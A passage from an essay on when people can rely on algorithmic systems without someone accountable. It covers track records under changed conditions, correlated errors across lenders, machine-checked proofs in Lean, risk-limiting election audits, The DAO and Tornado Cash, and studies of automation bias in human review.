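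Some runs of a system can't be repeated. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused guidance software that had worked properly on Ariane 4, and the software tried to store a figure for the rocket's horizontal speed in a space too small to hold it. Durán's response to this case is to require people to abandon an indicator of reliability once a better one is available to them. For Ariane 5, a test at the new rocket's speeds would have been better evidence than the software's good record on Ariane 4.

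### Records from other conditions

The Ariane failure is better seen as a case of changed conditions than as a rare error, since the same software would presumably have failed again on the same flight path. Face-recognition programs had a similar problem when people began wearing masks in the COVID-19 pandemic. Durán recommends suspending confidence in such a program until people stop wearing masks or engineers adapt it, much as you would stop relying on your eyesight in fog.

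This is good advice when the change is as obvious as a mask. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States by Durán's account. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgment. A Danish hospital could not have relied on the American record, though the mismatch doesn't prove that Watson was wrong.

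People can also change the conditions by acting on a program's forecasts. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a program that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The forecast was statistically accurate because hospitals had been giving those patients more intensive care. If doctors had used the forecast to decide whom to send home, the patients would have lost the care that kept their risk low.

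In other cases, nobody has thought of the condition that matters. NarxCare, an American program that rates patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, flagged a woman called Kathryn because it counted her pets' prescriptions as her own. Durán would let doctors and scientists debate such results and override the usual indicators in critical cases, which he calls "a partial return to a human-centric epistemology". The proposal is sensible, but it gives up some of what made reliabilism attractive, because confidence in NarxCare then depends partly on whether somebody listens to Kathryn, who could have explained that the prescriptions were for her pets.

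### Ten lenders with one system

A good record can also hide whether errors fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants who would have repaid, and one such applicant applies to all ten. If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse her is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same system, they make the same mistakes, and the chance is one in ten. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so no lender could detect the difference from its own record.

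Sharing only part of a system causes much of the same harm. Suppose the lenders use different programs but buy their data from one agency, and errors in its files make every lender refuse the same 2% of good applicants. Their other mistakes are independent and bring each lender's error rate up to 10%. The chance that all ten lenders refuse a good applicant is then about 2%, nearly all of it due to the agency. OQ was in a similar position, since applying to another bank that used SCHUFA's score would probably not have helped her.

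A shared system may still be more accurate than the programs it replaces. Suppose it wrongly refuses only 1% of good applicants, and 100,000 good applicants each apply to all ten lenders. With ten independent programs, the lenders would issue about 100,000 wrong refusals, but almost certainly everyone would get a loan from at least one lender. With the shared system, they would issue only 10,000, a record ten times better, but all of those refusals would go to the same 1,000 people, leaving them unable to borrow from any of the ten lenders. A regulator could find these people by following applicants from lender to lender, but not by auditing one lender at a time.

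The same problem affects second opinions. A patient who takes her scan to another hospital gains little if both hospitals use the same program to read it. It also affects fleets of driverless cars, because a faulty update could reach thousands of them in one night, whereas one drunk driver's impairment doesn't spread to other drivers.

### Who vouches for the figures

The public can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers only because people reported the crashes and the miles. America's road safety regulator requires companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and can investigate if it suspects gaps in the reports. According to IIHS, companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every crash they should, because breaking the rule could harm their business. But no rule requires them to report their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, while its competitors don't, so outsiders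 cannot calculate the competitors' crash rates.

So even if the bank doesn't need anyone to answer for each refusal, it still seems to need someone to answer for the figures in the system's track record. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to the regulator left out the dragging. In 2024, the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

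The larger the measured effect, the less the conclusion depends on the company's honesty. IIHS took its mileage figures from Waymo. Waymo would have had to report more than three times the miles its cars really drove for them to be no safer than human drivers by IIHS's count. If the cars had seemed only 5% safer, a small exaggeration could have explained the whole difference.

A reliabilist can reply that outsiders need not depend on a company's honesty if they can test its product themselves. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that two of the cars emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on ordinary roads. The researchers discovered this without having any authority over Volkswagen. But it took another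 year, and regulators who could refuse to approve its next models, to get the company to admit what the software did.

Testers who gain by finding faults have even less reason to hide them. A competitor, or a hacker who collects a reward for each fault, can produce useful evidence without being accountable to anybody. Insurance claims are similar, because people who are injured or whose cars are damaged have a reason to file them. Waymo describes a study of claims over 25 million miles driven by its cars, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were almost as large when the comparison was with people driving recent car models.

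Adversarial testing does not replace a track record. A tester who spends a month looking for applicants whom a credit program misjudges, and finds three, has learned little about how often it misjudges ordinary applicants. If she finds none, she can't apply the 3/*n* rule, because she chose her cases for their difficulty. Finding none is still good evidence if she is skilled and had enough access.

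Several testers are better than one, provided they don't all tend to miss the same faults. If each of three testers has a 20% chance of missing a fault, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. But if they all work from data the company selected, they may all miss faults that appear only in the data it left out.

Independent testing can therefore provide much of the evidence that, according to the evidential claim, accountability provides, but most people will still depend on the testers. OQ could not have tested SCHUFA's model herself. She would have needed someone to choose fair cases, publish the failures and measure what mattered to her, since, as Nyrup warned, a system can be reliable at something that harms the person it judges. The testers might answer to a court or a professional body, or competitors might be able to repeat their tests so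 easily that cheating would be pointless. She would still depend on testers unless she could check each result herself instead of relying on the track record.

Repeating a test is especially hard with credit scores. A competitor would have to wait years to see who repaid, and the figures would leave out everyone whom lenders had refused, unless a lender agreed to lend to some randomly chosen applicants it would normally turn away.

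## Procedures designed to need no trusted person

OQ depended on testers because she had no way to check her own score. Some procedures let anybody check each result, and their designers often say that users don't have to trust anyone. If they are right, such a procedure can deserve confidence no matter who runs it or whether that person answers to anybody. Computer-checked mathematical proofs come very close to requiring no trust in anyone. Elections and funds run by code depend more on people than their designers sometimes suggest.

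### Confidence in systems

Sociologists have long held that people trust systems as well as one another. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), first published in 1988, distinguishes confidence from trust by whether a person considered an alternative. People who leave home each morning without a weapon are confident, because it doesn't occur to them to do anything else. Parents who hire a babysitter trust her, because they could have stayed at home. If she does a bad job, they will regret their choice, whereas people whose confidence is disappointed blame something outside themselves.

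In earlier work, Luhmann wrote about "system trust", which closely resembles what he later called confidence. Keymolen (2016) explains that a patient with system trust does not need to think that every doctor in the hospital is personally trustworthy. She counts on medical training, second opinions and treatments that researchers have tested. In Luhmann's account, she therefore also counts on the system's internal controls, which she can rarely inspect.

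Morgner (2013) points out in *Trust and Confidence* that nobody can write a letter to the economy. Systems in this sense, such as money and the law, are hard to hold to account because, unlike people and organisations, they have no address to which anyone can send a complaint. Morgner thinks this lack of an address makes confidence in systems hard to destroy, since someone cheated by a bank will usually go on using money. It also makes misplaced confidence hard to notice.

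The British sociologist Anthony Giddens, in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), put more weight on the people the public meets. He called these meetings "access points". A passenger knows her safety depends on engineers and air traffic controllers she will never see, but she meets the cabin crew. Giddens thought their calm cheerfulness probably reassured passengers as much as any number of safety statistics. Keymolen, who is afraid of flying, describes boarding a plane to Canada and studying the flight attendants for signs of nerves, even though she knew the flight was safer per kilometre than the drive to the airport.

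She admits that the crew could not have prevented a crash, so their manner was poor evidence about the aircraft, though it made her feel better. Giddens adds that professionals usually keep their mistakes out of sight, because patients who knew about every slip would trust the staff less. An access point can thus support undeserved confidence in the system. The Post Office's helpline did this when its staff told subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon.

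### Rules in place of judgment

If a reassuring person is poor evidence of trustworthiness, an organisation can try to remove personal judgment from its decisions. The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) that officials and professionals adopt strict numerical rules mainly when others distrust them. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants said that standard figures often misled investors, who would do better to rely on an accountant's opinion. Regulators, who feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts without uniform rules, largely prevailed.

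The US Army Corps of Engineers had a similar experience with dams. A 1936 law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. Railways and electricity companies, which disliked competition from public works, sent representatives to Congress to attack the engineers' figures, and the engineers had to explain their methods in more and more detail. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency measured a dam's benefits by different methods and got contradictory results. The fight lasted more than a decade, and officials eventually concluded that every agency had to use the same method.

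Porter describes the authority of such experts as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". Others accept the economist's number because they assume the rules left her no room to choose it. The rules do help outsiders, who can object when she departs from them. But somebody chose the rules, and the dispute on the Kings River was about that choice.

Porter also says that rules are "never self-enforcing", because it normally takes other experts to establish that someone has broken them. This can take a lot of work, as in tax law, where the authorities write detailed rules, accountants look for gaps in them, and the authorities respond with more rules. An outsider who trusts the procedure still trusts the experts who police it, unless the rules are so exact that a machine can find every breach.

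### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematical proofs can meet that standard. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's language model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. This is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

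A reader can accept such a proof without trusting its author because Lean separates the proof from the program that checks it. The theorem has a formal statement, and its proof records every step and the rule that permits it. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. For example, if a proof uses the fact that every number divisible by 4 is even to show that 12 is even, the kernel checks that the general fact has been proved, that the proof shows 12 to be divisible by 4, and that the conclusion follows from these two facts.

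Other software finds the proofs that the kernel checks. That software can be complicated and unreliable, because the kernel rejects bad proofs. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts the kernel at about 5,000 lines, few enough for experts to read. People who distrust this kernel can use another. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *Lean* that anyone can export a proof and check it independently.

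Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release, for use with any proof of this kind:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, answered these questions within a day by running checks. They announced "full confidence" in the proof, as Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported.

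An outsider could do much of this too. In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) describes downloading the 175,187 files and compiling them without error in a little over 52 hours on a 20-core machine. According to Lean's output, the proof depended only on the three standard axioms that Mathlib uses throughout. A search of the files found no instance of "sorry", the word Lean users write to mark a gap in a proof.

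Schiller was responding to a critic, J. L. Nielsen, who had read parts of the code and found that a condition with a geometrical name was defined as true. Nielsen concluded that the whole proof was empty. That doesn't follow, because a proof that 12 is even remains valid if someone inserts the remark that 2 = 2. Schiller traced the nearly 1.5 million components on which the theorem depends. The trivial condition was among them, but the audit found no later step that used any information from it. Nielsen had shown that the code is badly explained, but not that it is wrong.

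Nobody yet understands the argument as a whole, and Schiller could not say where its main mathematical ideas lie. This is a difficulty for Koskinen, who wants somebody to understand and answer for whatever a scientist relies on. The proof would be just as good if Alpöge were a habitual liar, and Anthropic's strong commercial interest in success does not weaken it. The reader's attitude to the proof is warranted, whether one calls it trust or reliance.

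The reader depends on the people who wrote the kernels, and kernels have had bugs. But a bug would matter only if it affected every kernel that has accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran nanoda, a separately written kernel, on about 1.48 million components and found no error. Readers who still have doubts can write their own kernel without anyone's permission or cooperation.

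### What the checker leaves out

The kernel can verify that the proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), which describes almost two million lines of Lean code, says that its authors remain responsible for the definitions and for the claim that the formal theorem expresses the intended mathematics. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) also leaves it to people to compare the formal statement with the intended mathematics.

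Mistakes of this kind do occur. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) records a discussion in January 2026 of someone's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One participant, Tomas Skrivan, looked up the formal version of the problem that the claim relied on and said he thought that version was wrong. A small change in such a statement can make a great difference. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether smooth solutions exist for all time. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that they exist for *some* length of time, so even a flawless proof of that easier statement would solve nothing new.

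For the Riemann hypothesis, the comparison is fairly easy. The formal statement takes a few lines, and it means that wherever the zeta function equals zero, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is one half. Mathlib already contained this statement and the definition of the function, so Alpöge could not have adjusted them to suit his proof. How much people have to read depends on the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof.

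Less familiar statements take more work to check. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models wrote all the Lean code for a theorem behind a major result in quantum computing. The project's human supervisors and an author of the theorem's original paper then traced every definition in the main statement back to Lean's basic terms, looking for hidden assumptions and for a conclusion weaker than the one claimed.

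A kernel also does not show how people obtained a proof. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether the company had drawn on his unpublished work. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone willing to run the proof can check the mathematics. Settling the dispute over credit requires records and testimony, so the people involved still have to answer questions.

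### Elections that can survive bad software

Voting machines pose a harder problem because ballots are secret. A voter cannot follow her vote through the count, and officials cannot ask her later whether the machine recorded it correctly. In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed a requirement they called software independence. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable error in the election outcome.

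Software independence allows for faulty or malicious software. A touchscreen that keeps only an electronic total fails the requirement, because a fault could change the total and there would be no other record to check it against. A scanner that reads paper ballots passes if officials keep the paper, since people can count it. Rivest and Wack called a system *strongly* software-independent if people can also correct a detected error without repeating the election.

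Counting every paper ballot by hand is slow, so some American states use a risk-limiting audit. Auditors examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence for the reported result, and if they never get it, they count every ballot. With a risk limit of 10%, the audit has at most a 10% chance of confirming the reported winner if that candidate actually lost.

Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published a simple version in 2012, which is easiest to understand as a series of bets. Suppose one of two candidates is reported to have won with 55% of the vote. A gambler starts with €1, and before the auditors draw each ballot, she bets a tenth of her money, at even odds, that it is for the reported winner. Her money is multiplied by 1.1 if she is right and by 0.9 if she is wrong. The auditors put each ballot back before drawing the next, and they confirm the result once she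 has €10.

If the election was really a tie, her bets are fair, because ½ × 1.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 1. If the reported winner lost, her bets are unfavourable. Either way, she cannot expect to end up with more than the €1 she started with, so her chance of ever reaching €10 is at most one in ten, which is the risk limit.

If the reported result is right, her money tends to grow. Since it grows by multiplication, the average growth per ballot is easiest to calculate with logarithms:

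0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.00501

To reach €10 she needs total growth of ln 10, or about 2.303. Dividing 2.303 by 0.00501 gives about 460 ballots. The final ballot usually takes her slightly past €10, which raises the average to about 470.

The number of ballots the audit needs is about the same for a town as for a whole country. The margin matters much more. If the winner got 52%, the audit needs about 2,900 ballots on average. At 51% it needs about 11,600, and a full hand count may be simpler.

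The audit removes the need to trust the programmers, but it depends on many other people:

- Voters have to notice if a machine prints the wrong choice on their ballot. In a mock election that Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan described in 2020, machines deliberately changed one vote on every printed ballot. Without prompting, only 40% of voters looked at the printout, and about 7% told a poll worker that something was wrong.
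- Election workers have to keep the ballots secure and list how many each box contains, or the auditors cannot draw a fair sample.
- Someone has to choose the sample unpredictably. In Colorado, which began statewide audits in 2017, officials roll ten-sided dice in public.
- The auditors have to read ambiguous marks honestly.
- Officials have to order a full count when the audit requires one, and accept what it shows.

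Candidates' representatives can watch most of the audit, and it doesn't depend on any single person's honesty. But if the ballots have been in an unlocked room for a week, the audit's calculations are worthless, so someone has to be accountable for keeping the room locked.

### The DAO

The founders of The DAO wanted a fund that would need no trusted manager. It ran on a blockchain called Ethereum, a ledger that thousands of computers copy and update under shared rules so that no one company can alter it. Ethereum also runs programs that hold and pay out its currency, ether. Enthusiasts call such systems "trustless". *Blockchain Technology, Trust & Confidence* (De Filippi, Mannan and colleagues, 2022) re-examines that description using the distinction between trust and confidence.

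A German start-up, Slock.it, wrote the code and promoted the fund in spring 2016. Investors would vote on projects, and the code would pay for those they approved. Investors put in about 12 million ether, then worth some $150 million. Under the terms of sale, the code took priority over any description of it in words. Even so, the fund had "curators", people who vetted proposals before the code could pay for them.

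Investors who wanted to leave could withdraw their share. The code sent the ether before reducing the investor's recorded balance. On 17 June 2016, somebody used a program that responded to each payment by requesting the same share again before the balance changed, like a bank customer withdrawing another €100 before the clerk had recorded the first. The attacker repeated this to move about 3.6 million ether into a separate account. Five days earlier, one of Slock.it's founders had written that a newly discovered bug of this type put none of the fund's money at risk.

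Every computer on the network had run the code correctly. Someone claiming to be the attacker wrote in an anonymous letter that he had merely used a feature of the code. If the code was the entire agreement, it is hard to say why he was wrong. Most people still thought he had stolen the money, because investors had understood that each of them could withdraw only their own share. The code did not express that understanding, much as a formal theorem can fail to express what a mathematician meant.

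The code happened to lock the money in the new account for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to act. They wrote a version of the software that would move the ether into an account from which investors could reclaim it. In an informal vote weighted by ether held, about 87% favoured the change, but the voters held only around a twentieth of all ether. On 20 July most of the people running the network adopted the new software. A minority refused on principle and carried on with the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the money.

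The investors got their money back because developers, and the people whose computers kept the ledger, chose to help. They had no duty to help, and no forum could have held them to account if they had refused. Holders of ether who opposed the change had no one to appeal to either. The fund's investors had still depended on people, without knowing who those people were or what duties they had.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in 2017 that investors had relied on Slock.it and the curators all along. It therefore held that The DAO's tokens were securities, subject to the same law as company shares, though it brought no case.

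### Tornado Cash

Investors in The DAO recovered their money because people could still change the ledger. The developers of Tornado Cash tried to make sure nobody could change their program. Tornado Cash breaks the visible link between payments on Ethereum. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 100 ether, in a shared pool and keeps a secret code. She later withdraws the same sum to a new account by proving that she knows the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one.

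In 2020 more than a thousand people helped generate the numbers on which these proofs depend. Each added random data and was supposed to destroy it afterward. A forger would have needed everyone's data, so users had to trust only that at least one participant had been honest. The developers then gave up their power to alter the main pools. In May 2023 an attacker seized the voting system that governed the parts of Tornado Cash people could still change, but this gave the attacker no way to take the ether in the main pools.

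Criminals used the pools as well. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use the service. The Treasury said that North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it. Six users sued. The law allowed the Treasury to block the property of foreign persons, so the case depended on whether anyone could own the code.

A federal court in Texas sided with the Treasury in 2023, but the Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed the decision in November 2024. It reasoned that owners can keep others from using their property, which nobody could do with the unchangeable pools. The code had kept accepting the hackers' deposits despite the sanctions. The judges acknowledged the danger but said only Congress could fill the gap in the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

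Criminal courts examined what the developers had done. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. He had argued that the service ran by itself, and the court replied that it ran as he and his colleagues had designed it. He appealed. In New York, prosecutors stressed that another founder, Roman Storm, had helped run the website most people used to reach the pools and had profited from the service. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on those two charges.

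These decisions can be reconciled, because the Fifth Circuit found that nobody controlled the pools, while the criminal cases concerned people who had built them and still ran other parts of the service. But if the founders had published the code anonymously and never touched it again, a court would have had nobody to question and no way to stop the pools.

For depositors, the procedure was about as trustworthy as its designers promised. Anyone who could read the code could confirm that it would return their ether and that no manager could steal it. But making a program unchangeable to protect its users from dishonest operators also prevents honest operators from correcting any harm. This left people whose stolen money passed through the pools with no one to ask for help, even though they had never agreed to use the pools.

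### When checking can replace accountability

Outsiders who can check a result themselves don't need the evidence that accountability would give them, provided that the check meets three conditions.

Such a procedure needs a precise standard of correctness that captures what people want from the result. The Riemann hypothesis has one. The DAO's code was just as precise, but it set the wrong standard. The check must also be easy enough for those who doubt the result, or someone they choose, to carry out. Schiller's check took two days, and election auditors need to examine only a few hundred ballots. By contrast, even a lender has to wait years to see whether a credit forecast comes true.

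Finally, a failed check has to lead to a remedy. This hardly matters in mathematics, because readers who find an error can stop believing the theorem. When a result is used to decide what happens to people, someone must act on the check. From 2002, software in Washington State's prisons gave some prisoners too much credit for good behaviour. In 2012 a victim's family worked out by hand that his attacker was due for release too early, and told the prison authorities. Staff confirmed the error but repeatedly postponed the repair, which took three more years. In all, the state released roughly 3,000 prisoners too early. The rule was precise enough for a family to check the release date at home, but the check achieved little while officials could ignore it.

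Part of a welfare decision can meet all three conditions. If a benefits office refuses a claimant because her savings exceed €10,000, she can redo the calculation in a minute, and a tribunal can order the office to pay her. For more complicated rules, the office could attach a computer-checked proof that the refusal follows from the rules and the recorded facts. She would then not need an official to vouch for the calculation.

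The claimant might still have good reason to object if, for example, €4,000 in her account belongs to her sister, or the office has counted a lodger as a member of her household. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis* describes a system with the same limitation. A machine-learning program estimates how well patent claims match a product or document, and Lean checks what follows from the estimates. If an estimate is wrong, the answer can be wrong even though the proof is valid. The claimant therefore needs someone who will look at her evidence and has the power to correct the file. She may also need the money before the tribunal meets, since back pay will not undo an eviction. Legislators have to answer for whether €10,000 was a sensible limit, because no calculation can settle that.

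Parole is much less suited to a procedure that needs no trusted person. In England and Wales, the Parole Board must decide whether it is still necessary to confine a prisoner to protect the public, but the law sets no maximum acceptable chance of a new offence. The Board could adopt a number, such as 10%, and have a program compare each prisoner's risk score with it, as the Corps of Engineers compared benefits with costs. That would make the rule precise, but it would not show that 10% was the right figure or that the score measured the danger a particular prisoner posed.

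He could not check the score either. If the Board keeps him in prison, nobody finds out what he would have done outside. If it releases him and he commits no offence, that outcome is consistent with a forecast of 5% or 50%. A mistake about him might never be discovered, and no court can give him back a year in prison. He can verify the date he becomes eligible for parole, but to challenge the judgment that he is too dangerous to release, he needs somebody who has to hear his objections and can change the decision.

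## Whether human review supplies accountability

A prisoner who disputes a risk score, or a claimant whose file includes her sister's savings, needs a person to look at the case. The common remedy is human oversight, or a "human in the loop", in which someone reviews a program's output before it takes effect, or afterwards if the person affected objects.

Suppose a program recommends stopping a man's disability benefit, and an official must approve the recommendation. To check it, she needs his medical records and the grounds for the recommendation, time to read them, enough knowledge of benefit law to notice a mistake, and the authority to overrule the program without damaging her career. With all of these she can correct errors, but her review amounts to accountability in Bovens's sense only if she or her office must also justify the result to the claimant or a tribunal, and may face consequences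 for a bad one. An official who signs a hundred decisions a day without time to read them may well be answerable for them, but her signature gives the man little reason to think the decision about him is correct.

### Policies that assume a capable reviewer

Many governments required human review of algorithmic decisions before they had good evidence that reviewers could do the work. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement. Others preserved staff's discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, or required human involvement to be "meaningful", which usually meant that staff should understand the output and be able to override it.

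Green argued that people mostly cannot do what policies of human review require of them. He also thought the policies did harm, because promising a human check helps an agency adopt a program it could not otherwise defend, and gives the agency and its supplier someone to blame. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face-recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to a shop's video. The police chief attributed the wrongful arrest to sloppy detective work.

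Green's second objection depends heavily on his first. If reviewers caught most errors, a policy that relied on them would give the public a justified sense of security. Researchers have since often tested whether reviewers catch errors, mainly in studies of doctors.

### Automation bias

People tend to follow a program's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1992 flight simulator experiment, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots an automated checklist with an instruction to shut down the engine that was *not* on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although their instruments contradicted the instruction. Only a quarter of those using a traditional checklist made that mistake.

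Expertise does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans for signs of cancer with help from what they believed was an AI system. The suggested ratings were correct for the first ten scans, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
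|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the experimenters made up the suggestions. The figures therefore describe how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not how often they err with a real product. A hospital would probably not keep a program that was wrong in three scans out of ten.

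Training does not seem to stop reviewers from being misled by faulty advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of instruction that included how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They were free to ignore the chatbot. Those who received sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice had deliberate errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. Since the other three cases had no planted errors, the drop on those with errors was presumably about twice the overall drop.

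### Weak and strong bias

A reviewer may go wrong because she never looked at the contrary evidence, or because she looked and still deferred to the program. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call these weak and strong automation bias. They illustrate the weak kind with a study of 120 medical students who prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In simple cases, the errors students made by following advice rose 65.8% when the advice was wrong, partly because the students looked up less information. Jovchevski and colleagues regard this as negligence.

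For the strong kind, they cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own answer for the program's. The change improved the answer 29 times. In the other 38 cases, about 7% of all assisted estimates, the experts had already formed a correct judgment and gave it up for a worse one.

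One could object that these experts were sensible to defer, since a doctor who is unsure of herself may be right to follow a program she knows has a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. The program labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the program's training data included too few people with such incomes, but follows it anyway because it has usually been right.

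The officer does seem biased, because he ignores a specific reason to doubt the program in this case. But the reply doesn't show that all 38 of the pathologists' spoiled estimates were the result of bias. Anyone who defers to a more accurate source will sometimes exchange a right answer for a wrong one. A trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues also cite provides stronger evidence that deference can be excessive. Among players who had judged that a partner was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when they received advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

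An employer may be able to fix the weak kind by giving reviewers more time and better files, but that would do little for a reviewer who has read the file, reached the right answer and then doubted herself.

### Whether the pair does better than the program

Reviewers could follow some bad advice and still improve matters overall. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and updatable meta-analysis, combines results from many experiments. It reports differences in standard deviations so that studies with different performance measures can be compared. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. But in the 171 results that also included the program working alone, the pair did worse than the person or the program alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The same team had found a loss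 of 0.23 in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI.

The results varied greatly from study to study, and Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive a condition that explains much of the variation. Suppose the program is more accurate than the reviewer, and the reviewer never changes an answer on which the two agree. Then the pair beats the program if and only if more than half of her overrulings are correct, because each one gains or loses a right answer. (If she is the more accurate of the two, the same must hold for the cases in which she gives way.)

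Campagner and colleagues tested this on seven medical studies in which clinicians gave their own answer before seeing the program's. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Program alone | Together | Overrulings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
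| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The clinician and program together beat both the clinician alone and the program alone in only three of the seven studies. In the other four, Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians overruled the program too readily, although they describe these results as a "dominance trap", in which a strong program discourages people from correcting it. Across those four studies, clinicians who were wrong when the program was right kept their answer 66% of the time, while clinicians who were right when it was wrong gave up their answer only 14% of the time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) likewise cites a review that found people rely on AI too little more often than too much.

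The order of events probably explains part of the contrast with the mammography experiment. People tend to defend an answer they have already committed to, but to adopt the program's answer if they see it first. Officials who approve a program's proposals usually see its answer first.

Reviewers may also do better if they find out when they were wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answers during the task. When participants received explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better by 0.3, although that estimate is uncertain. No study had varied the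 feedback experimentally, so something else about those ten may account for the difference. If feedback is the cause, loan officers are badly placed to learn, because they get none on the applicants they refuse.

### A review that worked

Human review can perform poorly even without automation bias, as it does in Los Angeles debt cases. When a company there sues over an old debt and the debtor doesn't respond, which happens in about 94% of such cases, the company can ask for a default judgment. Court attorneys have about four minutes to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of some 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of them, for example because the company had sued too late,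 and reduced the sum in another 10%.

The team then built an assistant that assesses each requirement and quotes the passage in the file that supports its answer. They had 66 law students review cases, some with the assistant and some without. Averaged across requirements, students using the assistant were about 5.3 percentage points more accurate, and they took a quarter less time. On whether the company had sued in time, students alone were right in 78% of cases, the assistant alone in 87%, and students using the assistant in 88%. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some.

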